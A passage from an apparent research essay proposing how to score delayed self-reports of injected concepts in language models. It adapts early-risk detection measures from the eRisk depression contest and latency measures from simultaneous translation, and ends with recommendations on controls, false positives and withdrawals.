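$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-h_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{right name, kept to the end}]$$

A model would get full credit for a correct name that no reader could have guessed, and none for a name that the model's own words had already revealed. This rule works for scoring names but not stated probabilities, because the weight given to a trial depends on its outcome.

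Quiz clues also arrive on a known schedule, whereas nobody knows when the evidence for an injected concept becomes usable. Researchers could imitate that schedule by starting with a weak injection and strengthening it at fixed tokens. A well-behaved model would become more confident only as the injection got stronger, while a model with a default guess would name "apple" at the weakest step.

### Early warnings of depression

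The eRisk competition asks systems to read a person's online posts in order and raise an alert if the person seems depressed. In the 2026 contest, a system that chose to wait could still raise an alert later, but it couldn't withdraw an alert once raised, much as a language model can't erase a name it has written.

The competition's measure, the early risk detection error, charges 1 for a missed case and a smaller fixed amount for a false alarm. For a correct alert after $k$ items, it charges

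$$\text{cost}(k)=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{k-o}}$$

where $o$ works as a soft deadline. The charge is 0.05 three items before the deadline, 0.5 at the deadline and 0.95 three items after it. Applied to words with a deadline of 30, it would charge nothing for a right name at word 12 and treat one at word 43 as a complete miss. Model B in the earlier example would get no credit for any of its right names.

Self-reports would need a gentler curve, or a deadline suited to each case. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests an individual deadline for each user. For injected concepts, researchers could set a deadline for each layer, since models took longer to name a concept correctly when it was injected at a later layer. They would have to choose the deadlines before seeing the results, so that they couldn't fit them to the method they preferred.

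The penalties for errors would also have to change. The measure has no category for a true alarm with the wrong explanation, such as "I detect a thought about apple." Its penalty for a false alarm is only about 0.13, which *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) explains was just the share of depressed people in the test set. With a penalty that low, false alarms would far outnumber true ones if injections were rare in practice.

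Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, tries to prevent hasty alerts by requiring three confident rounds in a row. Compared with alerting after one confident round, this reduced false alarms from 17 to 16 on a validation set of 179 users and moved the typical alert from round 5 to round 6. The gain is tiny because most false alarms came from scores that stayed high. Nine users without depression scored above 0.90 throughout, and Chiu notes that some people write about depression with empathy. A rule that a name must lead at three checkpoints in a row would have the same weakness, since a model that puts "apple" first from the start would pass it.

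### Translation before the sentence ends

Simultaneous translators have to start before the speaker finishes. If they start too soon, they may commit to a word that the rest of the sentence shows to be wrong. A common measure, average lagging, compares the time $d_i$ at which a system produces word $i$ with the time $d_i^*$ at which an ideal translator would produce it if the words were evenly spaced:

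$$\text{AL}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}(d_i-d_i^*)$$

where $\tau$ is the first word produced once the input has ended. Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Late Than Never*, describe how early versions rewarded padding. When a translation was much longer than it should have been, its delays could become negative, so wordy systems looked fast. A self-report measure that divided the position of the name by the length of the reply would have a similar flaw, because a name at word 43 looks early in a reply of 400 words.

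Polák and colleagues also found a bias from words produced after the speaker stops. Test software usually lets the system finish its translation at that point without further delay, so those words are weak evidence of how it would perform live. Their measure counts only words produced before the input ends. The equivalent for self-reports is to separate names the model gives unprompted from those it gives because the software has ended the delay.

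The closest match to premature commitment comes from Hussein, Albasiri and colleagues (2026), in *All In Good Time*. They work out when the speaker has said everything needed for each translated word, and call a delay avoidable only after that point. If the evidence is complete at $e_i$ and the system produces the word at $t_i$, the delay is

$$d_i=\max(t_i-e_i,\,0)$$

In one example, a Spanish phrase has to be reordered in English, so a good translator must wait 460 milliseconds. If a system waits 480, the new measure counts only the extra 20 as delay. On a standard measure, a system that spoke before it had the evidence scored as nearly four times as fast as the one that waited 480. Under the new measure, a system gets no credit for speaking early, and leaving a word out counts as a delay.

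For self-reports, $e_i$ is hard to find, because a probe can show that activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model can use it. Researchers do know when they inject the concept, however. If they wait until the model has written 30 words, any concept it names before then can't be based on the injection, even if the name is right. They can then count the delay for later names from word 30. The formula doesn't penalize premature names, since it gives them a delay of zero, so researchers would have to report the share of premature names alongside the average delay.

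### What to report

None of these measures can be trusted without records that many studies don't yet publish. A study of delayed self-reports should report the following:

1. **Controls matched for length.** Trials without an injection should have the same delays as trials with one. There should also be enough of them. Lederman and Mahowald had no false positives in 30 control trials with Qwen, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and it would take about 300 clean trials to bring this down to 1%. It also helps to swap in text of the same length from another trial. When Carlon and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning about a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points, so the original text had contributed more than its length.

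2. **False positives by token.** A longer reply has more chances to claim a detection. If a delay raises detection from 30% to 36% but raises false positives from 1% to 8%, the model has mostly become readier to say yes.

3. **The same denominator at every token.** Every injected trial should count at every token, even after the model has finished. Otherwise the late part of a curve describes only the trials that lasted that long.

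4. **Incoherent replies.** Injections can make a model write nonsense, and these replies should have their own curve. Lindsey counts them as failures. Lederman and Mahowald leave them out of their detection rates, and they kept settings in which as few as 5% of replies were coherent. If a model detected half of the injections in such a setting, that would be 2.5% of all trials.

5. **Withdrawals.** The record should include the first name, the last name and the token at which each change happened. When Carlon and colleagues let Qwen continue from reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, it kept the same wrong answer in 36% to 56% of cases, even with a long continuation. Changes away from right names matter just as much. If a delay makes a model correct ten wrong names and abandon ten right ones, its final accuracy stays the same.
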